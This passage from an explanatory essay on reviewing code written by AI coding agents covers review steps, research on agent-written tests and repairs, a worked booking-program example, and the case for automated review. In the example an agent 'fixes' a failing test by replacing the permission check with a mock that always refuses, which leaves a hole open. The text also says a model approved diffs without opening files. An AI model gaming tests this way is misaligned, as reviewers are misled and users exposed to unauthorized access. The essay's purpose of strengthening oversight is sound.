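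4. Confirm the requirement itself. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, the shared failures were concentrated in a few difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Many programs drew a circle through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contained them. This is evidence that several models can misread the same text in the same way. It is an inference that a person will notice, and the person who wrote the request may be the wrong one to ask. For security, the reviewer should at least establish who may do what before reading how the code enforces it.

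5. Inspect the changed tests, and look for old tests that no longer check the right thing. The evidence here is mixed. Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, compared 114,134 pull requests in 391 Java projects. Those with agent involvement added tests more often than human ones of the same size in the same project, but modified and deleted them less often. So there is little sign that agents routinely remove inconvenient tests. The same paper cites research in which agents repaired failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed and no longer checked the updated behaviour. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that agents were more likely to add mocks, which are stand-ins for real parts of a program. A test that replaces the permission check with a mock cannot show whether the real one works.

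6. Treat a repair of a repair as high risk. There is evidence that single repairs often cause new problems. Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, had four Claude models repair their own Python programs, and 15% to 22% of the repairs added at least one kind of scanner warning that was not there before. The total number of warnings still fell, so the repairs were useful on average. In earlier work that Agyekum and Santos cite, bug fixes had introduced the 78 regression vulnerabilities that researchers studied at Mozilla. *Process-based Indicators of Vulnerability Re-Introducing Code Changes* (2025) describes security fixes in the image program ImageMagick that brought in new vulnerabilities. None of these studies measured second repairs separately, so the extra caution is an inference. A second repair does at least show that somebody misunderstood the code once already.

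When people have little time to check, they should probably spend most of it on the unchanged code and the requirement. Tools can do more of the work in the other steps.

### Three revisions of the booking program

Suppose Ben has approved the version of the club's program in which `cancel` checks that a booking belongs to the member cancelling it. A test confirms that Ben cannot cancel Ana's seat with this function. Ana then asks an agent for three revisions before sending the result to Ben for review.

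| Revision | Ana's request | The agent's edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Let committee members cancel any booking | Adds a committee page and changes the check in `cancel` to allow committee members |
| 2 | Fix the committee page, which times out | Moves the check from `cancel` to the two web pages, so it runs once per request |
| 3 | Fix the test that now fails | Makes the test use a page, and replaces the permission check with a mock that always refuses |

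All the tests pass after the third revision. If Ben compares that revision only with the second, he sees a few changed lines in a test. If he compares it with the version he approved, he sees that `cancel` no longer checks ownership and that each web page now has a similar check.

The check has moved, so Ben asks for a list of everything that calls `cancel`. The list includes the two pages and a file the agent never touched, which handles the cancellation link in the club's reminder e-mails. That file takes a booking number from the link and relies on `cancel` to refuse anyone but the owner. Because `cancel` no longer does this, a member can change the number and cancel someone else's seat.

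Ben then confirms the requirement. The minutes of the last meeting show that the club gave this power only to the secretary. Ana wrote "committee members" in her request, and the agent did as she asked. An automated reviewer that compared the code with her request would have found no mismatch.

The changed test no longer detects either mistake. Because the mock always refuses, the test would pass even if the real check let everyone through.

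The third revision repaired a failure caused by the second, which was also a repair. Ben therefore asks the agent to start again from the approved version instead of adding a fourth edit. The new version keeps the check inside `cancel`, allows only the owner and the secretary, and looks up the secretary once per request. Ben adds tests in which he tries to cancel Ana's seat through the page and through an e-mail link, and a test in which the treasurer tries to cancel it. He then compares the new code with the approved version again.

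Almost every step in this example turns up a fault, which would happen in few real chains of edits, and a careful reviewer might have found these faults in another order. But the code behind the e-mail link and the minutes of the meeting are not in any of the three diffs, so reading the diffs more slowly would not have been enough to find all the faults.

### The case for replacing line-by-line reading

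*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that agents should take over most code review. Monperrus contends that people cannot thoroughly check hundreds of plausible lines and soon approve whatever passes the tests, so their approval gives only an appearance of assurance, and that human review cannot keep pace with agents. Under this proposal, an independent agent would review each change, and human approval would be reserved for high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which a named person is legally responsible.

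In the example with 1,000 changes, the automated reviewer leaves five vulnerabilities. A person who spends 15 minutes on every change would work for 250 hours and find 1.5 of them at a detection rate of 30%. They would find 0.6 at a rate of 12%, which is what reviewers without security instructions achieved in the 2022 experiment by Braz and colleagues. By comparison, a review by Opus 5.5 in SecPRBench took 1.4 minutes and cost about 44 cents on average. If these rates are even roughly right, reading every line of every change is a poor use of people's time.

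Having a model review its own code also has some value. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 of their own programs that a formal method had proved vulnerable, and they flagged 70. The experiment included no safe programs, so it doesn't show whether the models can tell vulnerable code from safe code.

Tests are a weaker substitute for human review than they may seem. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) measured what share of the lines added by agents were run by tests. Existing tests ran 61.5% of them in Java projects and 27.0% in Python projects. When agents also changed tests, coverage rose in only 36% of the Java pull requests and 22% of the Python ones. Error-handling code was the least tested. In both languages, more than 80% of the lines in error-handling blocks were never run.

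Even full coverage would not guarantee that the tests check security. If a test has Ana cancel her own seat, the line with the ownership check runs and counts as covered, even though no outsider tries to cancel her seat. If an agent deletes that line, coverage can still be full because it measures only the lines that remain.

Enforced constraints are stronger when they are outside the code that the agent can edit. If the club's database allowed only the owner and the secretary to cancel bookings, moving a check between functions could not let anyone else cancel them. The controls in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* apply a similar idea to each revision. But a constraint still depends on someone writing the right rule. If Ana had based the database rule on her mistaken request, it would have let the whole committee cancel bookings.

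Monperrus acknowledges that a model may overlook the same vulnerabilities it tends to write, and suggests requiring several independent agents to agree. This remedy is limited because models can miss the same vulnerabilities, as all eight models did in 23 cases. The N-version experiment that Monperrus co-authored also shows this limit.

Automation is easiest to justify for routine changes, such as edits to a function that formats meeting dates, when people have already specified the correct behaviour in tests and mistakes are easy to notice and undo. It is hardest to justify for changes to permissions, logins, payments and file access, which can pass every test and still give someone access they shouldn't have.

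A team that adopts this approach also has to identify its high-risk changes. Size is a poor guide, because Opus 4.7 approved some small diffs without opening a file. It is safer to choose by what the code protects, and to include functions that protected code relies on. The agent's "Simplify booking code" commit was short and broke no tests, so people would not have reviewed it if they checked only large or complicated changes.
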